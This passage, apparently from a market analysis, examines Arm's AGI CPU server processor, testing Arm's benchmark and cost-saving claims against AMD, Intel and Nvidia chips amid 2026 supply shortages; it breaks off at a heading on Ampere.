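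IDC's figure is close to Arm's, but it measures share of server revenue, which includes the GPUs, memory and everything else in the machine. If a market consisted of nine x86 servers at $10,000 each and one Arm-based GPU system at $90,000, Arm would have half of the revenue with a tenth of the machines. Because such expensive machines raise Arm's revenue share, its share of all servers sold is likely to be well below 45%.

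*AMD Snatches More Server CPU Share As Intel Rallies In Desktop Market* (Lilly, 2026) reported that AMD had 35.5% of x86 server processors in the third quarter of 2026. Intel had nearly all the rest. These figures exclude Arm, which has been gaining on both companies in servers, while AMD has been gaining on Intel. Intel can still sell more as its share falls because the market is growing.

### The shortage

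Server CPUs were once fairly easy to buy, even when accelerators were scarce. Hsiao (2026) reported in *Server CPUs are AI boom's next scarce commodity* that by July 2026 the shortage had spread from Nvidia's accelerators to memory, networking equipment and then CPUs. Server CPU prices had risen by more than 40%, and Chinese cloud and internet companies were signing long-term purchase commitments with Intel and AMD. These agreements typically covered volumes for about a year, and sometimes two years or longer, but did not fix the price, according to James (2026) in *Intel and AMD sign long-term server CPU deals with Chinese customers*.

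Customers who accept such terms must be more worried about getting no chips than about overpaying. This fear of shortage helps Arm, which can offer another source of supply before it has proved its chip is better. But the agreements also commit some buyers to x86 for the next year or two, when Arm hopes to establish itself.

Many of Arm's rivals also depend on TSMC. Burke named TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity as a risk for the AGI CPU, because the big AI chip companies are competing for the same production lines. Amazon's Graviton5 and Microsoft's Cobalt 200 are also 3-nanometre chips. Intel makes its Clearwater Forest server chip with its own 18A process, so that chip doesn't compete for TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity. AMD's new server chip, Venice, uses TSMC's 2-nanometre process, so AMD competes with Arm less directly for wafers, though both still need packaging and memory.

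The memory shortage affects every seller, whatever the instruction set. In November, *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the shortage had tripled the cost of CPU servers with large amounts of memory, and that some server makers had raised prices by up to 45% months after customers signed contracts. Financial firms were paying anyway because they valued the computing power highly.

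Agents make the problem worse because their memory use varies so much. Chang and colleagues found that a sandbox's memory use typically peaked at about 0.8 gigabytes but could reach 28 gigabytes when it compiled and tested code. With one sandbox on each of an AGI CPU's 136 cores, the typical peak adds up to 109 gigabytes. If every sandbox reached 28 gigabytes at once, the server would need 3.8 terabytes. That is too unlikely to justify installing so much memory, but operators still have to decide how much spare memory to buy at today's prices. An efficient CPU core saves less money when its memory is so expensive.

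### Is there room for everyone?

The evidence on demand strongly supports Haas's argument that the market has room for many players. Intel's data centre revenue, AMD's share of x86 servers and Arm's income from licensees' server chips have all risen in 2026. 凤凰网 reported that Arm's data centre royalties doubled in the year to the third quarter. A new chip can sell in such a market without any existing supplier's sales falling.

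It holds less well for factory capacity. TSMC can't expand a 3-nanometre production line within a few months, so in the short run a wafer that goes to Arm is unavailable to another customer, which may be an Arm licensee. Arm would then earn revenue from its own chip but lose the royalty on the chip the licensee couldn't make, and the licensee would have reason to resent a supplier that was bidding against it for production.

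The effect is probably small for now. Nvidia and the cloud companies are much larger customers with longer commitments, so they can crowd Arm out more easily than Arm can crowd them out. But Arm is increasing AGI CPU capacity to meet demand, and Nvidia already faces supply constraints on Vera Rubin, its new combination of CPUs and GPUs, according to Lee and Li. If sales of Arm's chip grow, Arm will need more of this scarce capacity.

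More factory capacity would ease that conflict but increase competition for customers. A buyer may now take an AGI CPU because the x86 chip it wanted is sold out. Once supply recovers, Arm will have to win the order on price and performance. If demand from agents has grown more slowly than Arm expects, Arm will be taking some of those orders from Intel, AMD or its own licensees.

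## Is the AGI CPU better than Intel's and AMD's server chips?

Whether the AGI CPU is better depends on which x86 chip a buyer would otherwise choose. In Arm's October tests, it was about 20% ahead of AMD's EPYC 9755, a 2024 server processor, and almost 100% ahead when full racks were compared. AMD's newest processor is much faster than the 9755 and, by a rough estimate, does nearly as much work per watt as Arm's chip. No independent reviewer seems to have published a test of the AGI CPU yet.

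### What Arm claimed in March

Arm claimed at launch that the AGI CPU delivers more than twice the performance per rack of x86 systems, based on its own estimates. Awad said the comparison was with "the latest x86 systems" on "industry-standard workloads", but did not name the x86 chip or the programs.

Awad attributed the lead to more memory bandwidth, which lets more threads run at full speed when every core is busy, and to each Arm thread doing more work. These gains multiply, so if a rack had 40% more usable threads and each did 45% more work, the rack would do about twice as much in total.

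Arm also claims a capital saving of up to $10 billion per gigawatt of data-centre capacity, a figure that probably depends on the same ratio. TechSpot wrote that such claims needed a lot of third-party validation and that Signal65, a testing and analysis firm, was already looking into them. In the spring, xpu.pub's *Arm Chips Are Back, and This Time They Mean Business* noted that Arm had not released standard benchmark results or supplied systems for outside testing.

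### The October tests

In October 2026 Arm published a method for testing CPUs on agent work, along with results. Arm developed the method with Fujitsu, Meta and OpenAI, according to *Arm says its AGI CPU delivers nearly 2X the performance per rack* (Uko, 2026). All three have an interest in Arm servers, and Fujitsu designs its own Arm-based processors.

The method uses component tests and end-to-end tests. Component tests measure single pieces of software that agents rely on, such as a web server, a database or a sandbox. End-to-end tests run whole agent tasks. *GPU被CPU拖慢*, 郑's report for a Chinese financial news site, mentions SWE-bench, where an agent repairs real faults in open-source programs, and Terminal-Bench, where it works through a command line.

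Testers also have to keep response times within an agreed limit, because otherwise a chip could appear to support more and more agents while each became uselessly slow. Ravi Malhotra, who directs solution architecture for Arm's cloud AI business, said that one or two agents per core may already be enough for software development. Personal assistants can share a core more easily because their operations are short.

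The comparison covered seven workloads on the AGI CPU and the 128-core EPYC 9755. *智能体AI重写CPU考卷* (陶, 2026) reported the averages, and *Az Arm bemutatta új AGI CPU-ját* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026) gave four of the individual results.

| Test | Level | AGI CPU's result (EPYC 9755 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| fastText, which sorts text into categories | Chip | 1.97 |
| SWE-bench | Chip | 1.13 |
| Milvus, a database for similarity search | Chip | 0.95 |
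| MySQL, a conventional database | Chip | 0.88 |
| Average of all seven | Chip | About 1.2 |
| Tool use | Rack | 1.7 |
| Reasoning and planning, including similarity search and caches | Rack | 2.2 |
| End-to-end agents | Rack | 2.0 |
| Average of all seven | Rack | 1.99 |

Without the fastText test, the average lead per chip would fall from 20% to between 7% and 10%, depending on how Arm calculated the average. For an operator whose agents mostly query MySQL, the AGI CPU would be slower than AMD's chip but would still use less power.

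The lead per core is also given as about 20%. With 136 cores against 128, a 20% lead per chip would be only 13% per core. Arm may have tested its 128-core version, or the figures may be loosely rounded.

It is unclear who ran the tests. Arm advertises "independent testing" on its product page, but the footnote there describes the results as tested and validated by Signal65 "in collaboration with Arm". HardverFokusz.hu reports that Signal65 did no hardware testing of its own. These descriptions could both be true if Arm's engineers ran the machines and Signal65 checked their work. Signal65 is not tied exclusively to Arm, and its *Improving AI Inference with AMD EPYC Host CPUs* (2026) describes hands-on tests of AMD's processors in GPU servers. The results are better evidence than Arm's March estimates, but they are not fully independent because Arm helped design the method and took part in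 the testing.

### From 20% per chip to twice per rack

Uko describes the rack result as modelled. Arm did not measure two full racks, and most of the lead comes from power ratings.

AMD rates the EPYC 9755 at 500 watts, as xpu.pub confirms, and Arm rates the AGI CPU at 300. With 1,500 watts, an operator can run three of AMD's chips or five of Arm's. If each Arm chip is 20% faster, the five do as much work as six of AMD's, which is twice as much as three:

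1.2 × 500 ÷ 300 = 2.0

The extra speed contributes a factor of 1.2 and the lower power rating a factor of 1.67.

Racks hold whole servers, so the model also includes an estimate of each server's power draw. According to HardverFokusz.hu, a 24-kilowatt rack holds 13 AMD servers at 1,700 watts each, or 21 to 23 Arm servers. With 22 Arm servers, the calculation is 1.2 × 22 ÷ 13, or 2.03. The number of Arm servers probably varies because some workloads draw more power than others.

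The two calculations agree more closely than they should. If each server has two processors, as seems likely, AMD's processors account for 1,000 of the 1,700 watts. The other 700 go to memory, storage, network cards, fans and losses in the power supply. To reach 1.99, Arm's server can draw only about 1,025 watts, which leaves 425 watts for those other parts. Cooler processors need less fan power, but Arm's server has as many memory channels to fill as AMD's.

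| Power of a two-chip Arm server | Where the figure comes from | Arm's lead per rack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,025 W | Needed to reach the published result | 1.99 |
| 1,200 W | Rack power per server in Arm's March design | 1.7 |
| 1,300 W | The same 700 W for other parts as AMD's server | 1.6 |

The 1,200-watt figure is what Arm's air-cooled rack can supply to each pair of chips, so the chips may use less. Arm plausibly leads the EPYC 9755 by 60% to 100% when power is the limit, which is still a large advantage.

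Actual power use could make the AGI CPU's lead larger or smaller. Arm's 300 watts is a preset within a configurable range, and xpu.pub notes that the chip's peak could be higher. If the AGI CPU drew 350 watts on some workload and the EPYC drew 450, the AGI CPU's performance per watt of processor power would be 1.54 times the EPYC's.

### When power is not the limit

Arm's choice of measure is reasonable because many data centres run out of power before they run out of space, though some operators have other constraints. AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) also argues that buyers should compare the useful work that fits within a rack's power budget.

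Both chips have 12 memory channels, so an operator who can get only a fixed number of memory modules can equip about the same number of either chip. In that case, Arm's lead falls to a factor of 1.2, and it disappears if agents use up the memory before they use up the cores.

**Networking.** Twenty-two servers need more cables and switch ports than 13. When operators put CPUs and accelerators in separate racks, each step of an agent's task also crosses the network. *AMD unveils Helion as agentic AI fuels demand for data center CPUs* (Thomas, 2026) cites analysts who warned that this traffic could reduce the expected savings.

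An operator with plenty of power and little floor space may do better with AMD. AMD says a liquid-cooled rack can hold more than 27,000 cores with its 192-core EPYC 9965, while a comparable Supermicro rack for the AGI CPU holds 152 chips, or 20,672 cores. Arm has a 45,696-core design, but it needs a wider frame and 200 kilowatts.

### Newer and larger x86 chips

The EPYC 9755 was a defensible choice for Arm's test because its 128 full-sized cores come close to the AGI CPU's 136. But it was not the fastest chip in its generation for this kind of work. AMD also sells the 9965, whose cores are more compact and run at lower speeds. Arm compared its chip with the 9965 on at least one test, the time needed to create a sandbox, and found a reduction of up to 45%. *Arm fits up to 23 AGI CPU servers* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports this figure.

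AMD has since announced a new generation, code-named Venice. According to *AMD Announces EPYC 9006 CPUs, Instinct MI400X GPUs, And More* (Killian, July 2026), the largest model, the EPYC 9996, has 256 cores, each running two threads, and a default power of 600 watts.

AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) contains test scores for both generations, for Intel's Xeon 6980P and for Amazon's Arm-based Graviton5. The next table shows three groups of those scores relative to the EPYC 9755, which is set to 1. The first group is for running a complete machine-learning pipeline, the second is for finding similar items in a large collection, and the third combines several databases.

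| Chip | Cores / threads | AI pipeline | Similarity search | Databases | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 / 256 | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| AMD EPYC 9755 | 128 / 256 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AMD EPYC 9965 | 192 / 384 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.52 | 1.35 |
| AMD EPYC 9996 (Venice) | 256 / 512 | 2.21 | 2.04 | 2.38 | 2.20 |
| Amazon Graviton5 | 192 / 192 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 1.17 | 0.70 |

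AMD did not test the AGI CPU, but Arm and AMD both tested the EPYC 9755, so that chip can be used to compare their results. If the AGI CPU scores 1.2 on this scale, it compares with each x86 chip roughly as follows.

| x86 chip | Rated power | AGI CPU's relative speed, per chip | AGI CPU's relative speed, per rated watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Xeon 6980P | 500 W | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| AMD EPYC 9755 | 500 W | 1.2 | 2.0 |
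| AMD EPYC 9965 | 500 W | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| AMD EPYC 9996 (Venice) | 600 W | 0.55 | 1.1 |

These estimates are rough because they combine two companies' tests of different programs, and AMD's new "default CPU power" may not measure quite the same thing as the older ratings. AMD's full set of five test groups also implies a slightly smaller gain for Venice over the 9965, at 1.5 times instead of 1.6. Still, the AGI CPU is well ahead of the 2024 chips on power efficiency, especially Intel's. Its estimated lead of about 10% over Venice is too small for such a rough method to establish.

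Counting the whole server's power removes even that difference. If a two-chip Venice server also needs 700 watts for its other parts, it draws 1,900 watts. A rack of them would then do 1.97 times the work of a rack of EPYC 9755 servers, close to Arm's published figure of 1.99.

Venice can also slightly exceed the AGI CPU in memory bandwidth per core, one of the reasons Awad gave for Arm's lead. According to AMD's white paper on the new chips (AMD, 2026), Venice has 16 memory channels that accept a faster type of module, running at up to 12,800 million transfers a second. That works out at 6.4 gigabytes a second for each of 256 cores, compared with 6.2 for the AGI CPU. With the ordinary modules that AMD used in its tests, Venice's figure drops to 4.0, so Arm keeps its advantage if buyers can't find or afford the faster memory.

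Most buyers will be able to compare the AGI CPU directly with AMD's Venice. Arm expects its first commercial deliveries between January and March 2027, and xpu.pub reported that AMD planned to ship Venice in 2026. On 12 October, AMD announced Helion, a complete rack design with up to 32,768 Venice cores. In *最高支持3.2万个CPU核心！AMD推出Helion智能体AI机架*, 李 expected Helion to go on sale in November, but Tom's Hardware's *AMD debuts Helion reference design for agentic AI servers* says it will ship next year.

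AMD gave no power or cooling figures for Helion (Udinmwen, 2026, *AMD is preparing a massive overhaul of the data center rack*). But its 32,768 cores would require 128 of the largest chips, which at 600 watts each would need 77 kilowatts before anything else in the rack. The standard-width rack that Arm showed in October also holds 128 chips, which need 38 kilowatts. A company with older, air-cooled rooms may find Arm's rack much easier to install, even if the two do similar work per watt.

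Intel's position is harder to judge. The Xeon 6980P dates from 2024, like the EPYC 9755. Intel's newer Clearwater Forest has a different design, with up to 288 small cores that run one thread each, and neither Arm's October comparison nor AMD's July tests included it.

Arm's second AGI CPU could change the comparison again. xpu.pub expects it to use the next generation of Neoverse cores.

### Where a $10 billion saving could come from

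By Arm's own figures, a company replacing 1,000 EPYC 9755 chips would need 833 AGI CPUs, only a sixth fewer. With one memory module per channel, it would also need a sixth fewer modules. But the processors would use half as much power, 250 kilowatts instead of 500.

The saved electricity is worth fairly little. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, using 250 fewer kilowatts saves $219,000 a year, or about $220 for each AMD chip replaced. The larger saving is in construction. If a gigawatt of Arm servers does the work of two gigawatts of x86 servers, the operator avoids building the second gigawatt of data center capacity. By a common rule of thumb, the building, power supply and cooling cost around $10 million per megawatt, so this would save about $10 billion.

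Arm has not published its calculation, so the match may be a coincidence. But if Arm did calculate the saving in roughly this way, it shrinks quickly as x86 chips improve. With the estimated lead of 1.5 over the EPYC 9965, the operator needs half a gigawatt less power and saves $5 billion. With a lead of 1.1 over Venice, it saves about $1 billion. These figures also assume that a whole gigawatt goes to CPU servers, but an AI data centre uses much of its power for accelerators.

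The AGI CPU's price could increase the saving or wipe it out, but neither its price nor Venice's is public. By the estimate above, Venice does almost twice as much work per chip, so Arm would have to charge just over half as much per processor to match it on hardware cost alone.

### One thread per core or two

The AGI CPU runs one thread per core, which gives up some total output for steadier speed. For example, if a second thread raises an x86 core's total output by 30%, each thread runs at 65% of the speed it would have alone, and a 10-second job takes about 15 seconds.

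The extra output is usually worth having for thousands of short database requests, but the delay may matter more for a coding agent waiting for a program to compile. According to 郑, Malhotra told reporters that a slow CPU leaves expensive GPUs idle. That is a risk when a GPU serves only a few agents. When hundreds are queuing, the GPU can work on another agent's request, so the delay mainly affects the user.

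An operator can switch off the second thread on each core of AMD's chips, so Arm's design isn't the only way to get steady performance. In its own tests, AMD left both threads on for the AI pipeline but turned the second off when running small language models on the CPU.

Cloud providers normally rent out processing power in virtual CPUs. On an x86 chip with two threads per core, a virtual CPU is usually one thread, so a customer who rents 32 of them gets 16 physical cores. On an Arm chip such as Graviton, the same customer gets 32 cores. Two machines with the same number of virtual CPUs can therefore perform very differently, even if their cores are equally fast.

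### A cross-check from Graviton5

AMD's July results for Amazon's Graviton5 also help test Arm's claims, because Graviton5 reportedly uses the same Neoverse V3 core as the AGI CPU. Graviton5 has 192 cores and the AGI CPU has 136, so its scores need to be scaled down. The resulting estimate is rough because the chips also differ in clock speed and memory, and AMD tested Graviton5 on a rented cloud machine.

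The scaled database score is 0.83 times the EPYC 9755's. Arm's own MySQL result was 0.88, so results from two rival companies put AMD's chip ahead by roughly similar margins.

Arm's and AMD's results disagree sharply on similarity search. The scaled Graviton5 score is only 0.23, while the AGI CPU reached 0.95 in Arm's test with Milvus. Similarity search compares long lists of numbers, and processors speed this up with vector instructions that handle several numbers at once. AMD's vector units are 512 bits wide, while each V3 core has two 128-bit units. AMD chose a search method that relies heavily on these instructions, whereas a full database such as Milvus also spends time on other work. Either company could defend its choice, and a buyer with a large search system would have to test its own software.

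### Moving software from x86

A faster or more efficient chip saves money only if the customer's software runs on it. Recompiling a program is often the easy part of moving it to Arm. AMD's white paper lists much of the rest: checking every third-party component, recertifying applications, adjusting build systems, measuring performance, confirming that software suppliers will support the new version, rebuilding system images and retraining staff. Companies may also need to run x86 and Arm servers side by side during the move. AMD says many problems appear outside the application, in test systems, packaging scripts, drivers and monitoring tools.

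AMD has an interest in making the move sound difficult, but the list is plausible. The list also applies to AI agents, because the tools they call are often existing databases and business systems. AMD offers EPYC processors in more than 450 server models, while Arm lists six commercial servers for the AGI CPU.

Migration costs depend more on the amount of software than on the number of servers. Suppose a company spends $2 million to move its programs, and each AGI CPU saves it $1,000 over the chip's life. The company would break even at 2,000 chips. Meta could easily buy more than that, but a medium-sized business might never buy that many.

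For many potential customers, much of this work is already done. xpu.pub considers the cloud companies' conversion of software to Arm more important than the chips they designed. SAP already runs its HANA database on Graviton, according to a company statement in Awad's launch post, so it has less to convert than a newcomer. New agent systems also have little old code to convert, and the Python scripts that models write usually run on either kind of processor.

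Coding agents are an exception. An agent changing a program that will run on x86 servers should test the x86 version, because a program can pass its tests on Arm and still fail on x86. Translating x86 code to run on Arm would work in some cases but would slow the tests down. Operators that serve many outside software companies may therefore need to keep some x86 servers for sandboxes, however efficient Arm's chip is.

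### Rival benchmarks

AMD has answered Arm only indirectly. Its June and July comparisons cover EPYC, Intel's Xeon, Nvidia's Vera and Amazon's Graviton5, but do not name the AGI CPU. AMD also stresses that customers can install EPYC now without changing their software. Futurum's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon* describes the June message as aimed at Nvidia and Intel.

AMD's June figures are also modelled. At 100 kilowatts per rack, AMD estimated that the EPYC 9965 would do about 1.6 times the work of the Xeon 6980P. Its figures imply that Venice would do about 1.4 times the work of the 9965. That gain is smaller than in the July chip tests, partly because fewer Venice servers fit within the power limit. If the June ratio is the better guide, Arm may keep a small lead over Venice per rack.

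郑 reports that Intel has also tested its Xeon 6 processors on agent tasks, emphasizing total output and running many agents at once. The three companies use different programs, set-ups and averaging methods, so their headline results can't be compared directly.

At a briefing on 22 October, a reporter asked Malhotra whether this was taking the industry further from a common standard. *用AGI CPU切入智能体AI基础设施，Arm押注“机架效率”的胜负手* (彦秋, 2026) reports the reply that Arm was offering a method as a starting point, and that a new agent benchmark was appearing almost every week or two. Malhotra advised customers to look at the components that resemble their own work instead of relying on a single score. That advice is sensible, but it is somewhat at odds with Arm's advertising of "up to 2x".

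Independent reviewers have begun to develop their own tests. *Our first step at defining a CPU benchmark for agentic AI* (Roach, 2026) describes Tom's Hardware's first attempt to measure a CPU's output on agent work without using a GPU. The most useful next test would run the same software on the AGI CPU and Venice, in servers with equal amounts of memory, and measure the electricity each complete server draws.

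## Does the AGI CPU compete directly with Nvidia and other sellers of Arm server chips?

The AGI CPU competes directly with Nvidia and other sellers of Arm server chips, and its closest rival is Nvidia's Vera. Both are merchant chips, which any company can order, unlike in-house chips such as Amazon's Graviton. A company that wants Arm processors for its own servers can therefore buy Arm's chip instead of Nvidia's, or the reverse.

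Software makes it easier for Arm to take customers from its own licensees than from Intel or AMD. A company that has moved its programs from x86 to Arm has already done most of the work of running them on any Arm server. Nvidia's Vera and the AGI CPU both follow version 9.2 of the Arm instruction set, so a customer could switch between them with some testing and tuning.

### Vera and the AGI CPU

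Nvidia's first server CPU, Grace, uses 72 cores designed by Arm. Nvidia sold Grace mainly as a companion to GPUs but offers its later CPU, Vera, as a general-purpose processor, according to TechSpot. Nvidia launched Vera on 16 March (Nvidia, 2026), eight days before Arm announced the AGI CPU. Nvidia designed Vera's "Olympus" cores itself, so it no longer has to wait for Arm's next core, though it still needs a licence for Arm's instruction set.

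| | AGI CPU | Vera |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 136, designed by Arm | 88, designed by Nvidia |
| Threads | 136 | 176 |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.85 TB/s | 1.2 TB/s |
| Memory bandwidth per core | 6.2 GB/s | 13.6 GB/s |
| Largest rack | 336 chips, 45,696 cores | 256 chips, 22,528 cores |

Vera has fewer cores than the AGI CPU and more than twice the memory bandwidth per core. That bandwidth comes from LPDDR5X, a low-power memory first used in phones. Each Vera core can run two threads, and Nvidia says its method keeps their speed predictable. Arm claims the same advantage for running only one thread per core. With two threads on every core, Vera has 6.8 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per thread, close to the AGI CPU's figure. With one thread per core, Vera is closer to Arm's 64-core version, which has about 13 gigabytes a second per core.

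Nvidia also promotes Vera for the speed of each core, calling it a "max single-threaded CPU at scale" (Ferreira, 2026, *Nvidia touts Vera CPU's single-threaded performance as its agentic AI advantage*). Arm puts more emphasis on how many cores fit within a power limit.

The racks differ in the same way. In March Nvidia showed a liquid-cooled rack filled only with Vera CPUs, and said it could run more than 22,500 separate software environments at full speed, or one per core. At one per core, Arm's largest rack could run twice as many, but its total memory bandwidth would be slightly lower, at 284 terabytes a second against Nvidia's 307. An operator with many light agents would probably prefer Arm's rack, while one whose agents often wait for a program to compile might prefer Nvidia's.

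Nobody seems to have published a test of the AGI CPU and Nvidia's Vera on the same software. Nvidia says Vera is 50% faster than "traditional" CPUs and twice as efficient, and Arm says its racks do about twice the work of x86 racks. The companies used different programs and different x86 systems, so these claims don't show which chip is better.

Arm and Nvidia both say that they designed their chips for AI agents. AMD has criticized Nvidia, and to a lesser extent Arm, for this claim. Nvidia replied that it had relied on basic principles and "product intuition" (Roach, 2026, *Nvidia says it's 'absurd' to assume that company predicted the agentic moment*). Its launch announcement had made a stronger claim, calling Vera the first processor "purpose-built for the age of agentic AI". Arm and Meta began work on the AGI CPU in 2023, before agents were a large part of computing. Both chips are better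 understood as general server processors that happen to suit agents, so they could compete for a wider range of work.

### Feeding Nvidia's GPUs

Vera has a strong advantage in supplying data to Nvidia's own GPUs. In the Vera Rubin system, CPUs and GPUs share a link with 1.8 terabytes a second of bandwidth, seven times the figure Nvidia gives for PCIe 6. That comparison appears to be with a single 16-lane slot, which carries about 256 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. All 96 of the AGI CPU's lanes together carry about 1.5 terabytes a second, but the GPUs have to share them with network cards and storage. Nvidia's link is also coherent, so the CPU and GPU can work on the same data without software having to synchronize separate copies.

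Nvidia's Vera Rubin, like the earlier Grace Blackwell, comes with Nvidia's own CPUs, which closes a large part of the market to the AGI CPU. GamesBeat's *Arm unleashes new agentic AI designs* cites IDC figures of $53.0 billion for Arm-based accelerated servers and $34.6 billion for x86 ones. Much of the Arm total comes from Nvidia's systems, where Arm's chip can't simply replace Nvidia's CPU.

Customers have more choice of CPU with standard GPU servers, where the CPU sits on a separate board. Nvidia now offers a design for these with Vera as the host CPU, but Vera still has to compete with other processors. Oracle also plans clusters in which Intel's Xeon 6 processors host Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, according to *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* (Roach, 2026). An AGI CPU could in principle host them too, and the cloud company Verda plans to run it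 alongside Nvidia's GPU systems. Nvidia also licenses its link to outside chip designers and is working with Intel on x86 processors that use it, so a later Arm chip might also use it to connect to Nvidia's GPUs.

### Serving other companies' accelerators

The AGI CPU has a better chance with companies that compete against Nvidia's GPUs, such as the accelerator makers Cerebras, Positron, Rebellions and FuriosaAI. They could use Nvidia's Vera CPU, but they would then depend on their largest competitor for a scarce part, and they would have no use for Vera's fast link to Nvidia's GPUs.

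AMD and Intel also sell accelerators, so the same worry applies to their processors. Arm doesn't yet sell a rival accelerator. On Arm's page of partner statements, Positron's Mitesh Agrawal calls the AGI CPU "a natural foundation" for new AI infrastructure, and FuriosaAI says the partnership lets it extend its chip's efficiency to the whole system.

Arm is likely to take most of these sales from Intel and AMD, because Nvidia was never likely to win them. Arm could still hurt Nvidia indirectly. If a cheaper or more efficient CPU makes a Positron or Rebellions server more attractive, some customers may buy fewer Nvidia GPUs, which earn Nvidia far more than Vera does.

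### General agent work

Arm and Nvidia compete most directly for the ordinary computing that agents need, such as running code, querying databases and managing sandboxes. A separate rack of CPUs can do this work over a network, so customers can buy CPUs and accelerators from different suppliers. On its product page, Nvidia recommends placing a rack of its Vera CPUs beside its GPU racks for these tasks, and Arm recommends the AGI CPU for them too.

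The two companies also have many of the same customers.

| Buyer | Vera | AGI CPU |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Testing it, and using the older Grace | Co-developer and lead customer |
| OpenAI | Received early chips in May 2026 | Named as a customer at launch |
| Oracle | Offers it in its cloud | Plans to offer it in its cloud |
| ByteDance | Named among companies planning to deploy it | Preparing agent sandboxes on it |
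| Cloudflare | Named among companies planning to deploy it | Named as a customer at launch |

ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, is bringing the first agent sandboxes on the AGI CPU to market, according to GamesBeat. Simon McIntosh-Smith of the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing in England says the centre is "evaluating" the chip. The centre's Isambard-AI machine uses Nvidia's Arm-based Grace processor, so the evaluation shows that an existing user of Nvidia's Arm processors regards the AGI CPU as a possible alternative, though the centre may not order it.

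Arm and Nvidia also share server makers. The four that Arm named at launch, ASRock Rack, Lenovo, Quanta and Supermicro, are all on Nvidia's list for Vera. They can sell both, but they have to design, test and support a separate product for each, and may put more effort into whichever sells more units.

### Nvidia's head start

So far, the AGI CPU's direct competitor is Nvidia's Vera processor. Channel Dive reported that Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in May that the company expected $20 billion in revenue from Vera this year. Nvidia had just delivered the first processors to Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Oracle. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, later clarified that the figure covered only Vera processors sold on their own, The Market Online (2026) reported.

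That is a forecast, and it may include other parts of the server besides the processor. Even so, Nvidia expects more revenue from standalone CPUs in one year than the $15 billion Arm is targeting for fiscal year 2031. Oracle's customers have also been able to rent standalone Vera processors since October 2026, while Arm has not yet begun commercial deliveries.

Nvidia widened the range again in November, when it announced a rack for scientific computing with 192 Vera CPUs and about 300 terabytes of memory, or roughly 1.5 terabytes per CPU. DKRZ, the German climate computing centre, has chosen Vera for its next supercomputer. Vera's memory bandwidth gives it a clearer advantage in simulations than in running large numbers of small agents, because many simulations spend much of their time fetching data from memory.

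Nvidia's next target is ordinary businesses. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* that Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and others expect to sell standard GPU servers with Vera in the first half of 2027. C.R. Howdyshell, who runs the Nvidia reseller Advizex, doubted that businesses would adopt them quickly, because many have standardized on x86 and are still new to Arm.

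Arm faces the same reluctance with the AGI CPU, so Arm could benefit if Nvidia overcomes it. A business that converts its software for Vera could later run much of that software on the AGI CPU.

Nvidia is also better placed to get parts. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade. Arm is still looking for more manufacturing capacity for its first chip. During a shortage, customers may prefer the supplier that can promise delivery, even if the other chip would suit their software slightly better.

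### Meta buys from both

In February 2026, five weeks before Arm announced the chip it had developed with Meta, Meta agreed to deploy "millions" of Nvidia processors over the next few years. Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026) reported that the deal included Meta's first use of Nvidia's Grace as the main processor in computers without GPUs. Meta already accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue.

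The "millions" include GPUs, and neither company has published a separate number for CPUs. But they described the project as the first large-scale deployment of Grace alone. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data-centre computing business, said Meta had seen up to twice the performance per watt on certain workloads. Meta was also testing Vera, with "very promising" results. Tom's Hardware reported that large deployments of Vera alone could begin in 2027.

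Meta could therefore be installing both Vera and the AGI CPU in large numbers next year. It is now expanding so fast, and processors are so scarce, that it may buy all it can get of both. If it needed only a fixed number of processors, every Vera it bought would reduce its need for Arm's chip. Its orders from Nvidia aren't evidence that it has lost confidence in the AGI CPU, which wasn't available in quantity when it signed the February deal.

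They do show that Meta isn't committed to buying only the processor it helped design. With two suppliers of Arm chips, Meta can bargain over price and move work between them if one is late, without rewriting its software. Nvidia has an advantage in those negotiations because it can offer CPUs, GPUs and networking equipment together, while Arm has much less to offer in one contract. However, no public evidence shows that Nvidia has made GPU supplies depend on CPU orders.

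Supply should ease at some point, and Meta's purchases will then be better evidence of whether the AGI CPU and Nvidia's Vera compete. If Meta orders less of one chip as it orders more of the other, it is treating them as substitutes. If it keeps buying both for different jobs, perhaps Vera for work that needs a lot of memory bandwidth and the AGI CPU for its apps, Arm and Nvidia may have less reason to worry about each other.

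### What Nvidia has said and done

Nvidia, which once tried to buy Arm, has been publicly friendly about the launch. Huang's launch statement said the two companies were "creating one seamless platform, from cloud to edge to AI factories". It did not mention the AGI CPU, although the statements from Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and Marvell in the same Arm announcement all did. The omission is noticeable, but a few sentences of praise are weak evidence of what a company intends. Huang has also since resigned, as Nvidia announced on 12 November 2026, and Kress is interim chief executive.

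Nvidia's product decisions are better evidence of its plans than the statement is. It designed its own core, began selling Vera without GPUs, and has announced a successor to that core. *Nvidia's Vera CPU targets go beyond Intel and AMD* (Liang, 2026) argues that Nvidia is also pursuing cloud companies that design their own CPUs, such as Amazon and Google. Amazon is already taking some standalone Vera processors.

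These decisions may not be a response to Arm. Nvidia must have begun designing Vera years before Arm announced its chip, and it already had good reason to want some of Intel's and AMD's revenue. No public evidence shows that Nvidia has cut its use of Arm technology or refused to work with a customer because of the AGI CPU.

Arm continues to promote Nvidia's Vera chip, which its September presentation on the AGI CPU listed among the products that bring agents to Arm. Unlike an ordinary competitor, Arm has reasons to do this. Nvidia pays it for the technology, and Arm benefits when software companies support its instruction set, whoever sells the chip.

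### Ampere

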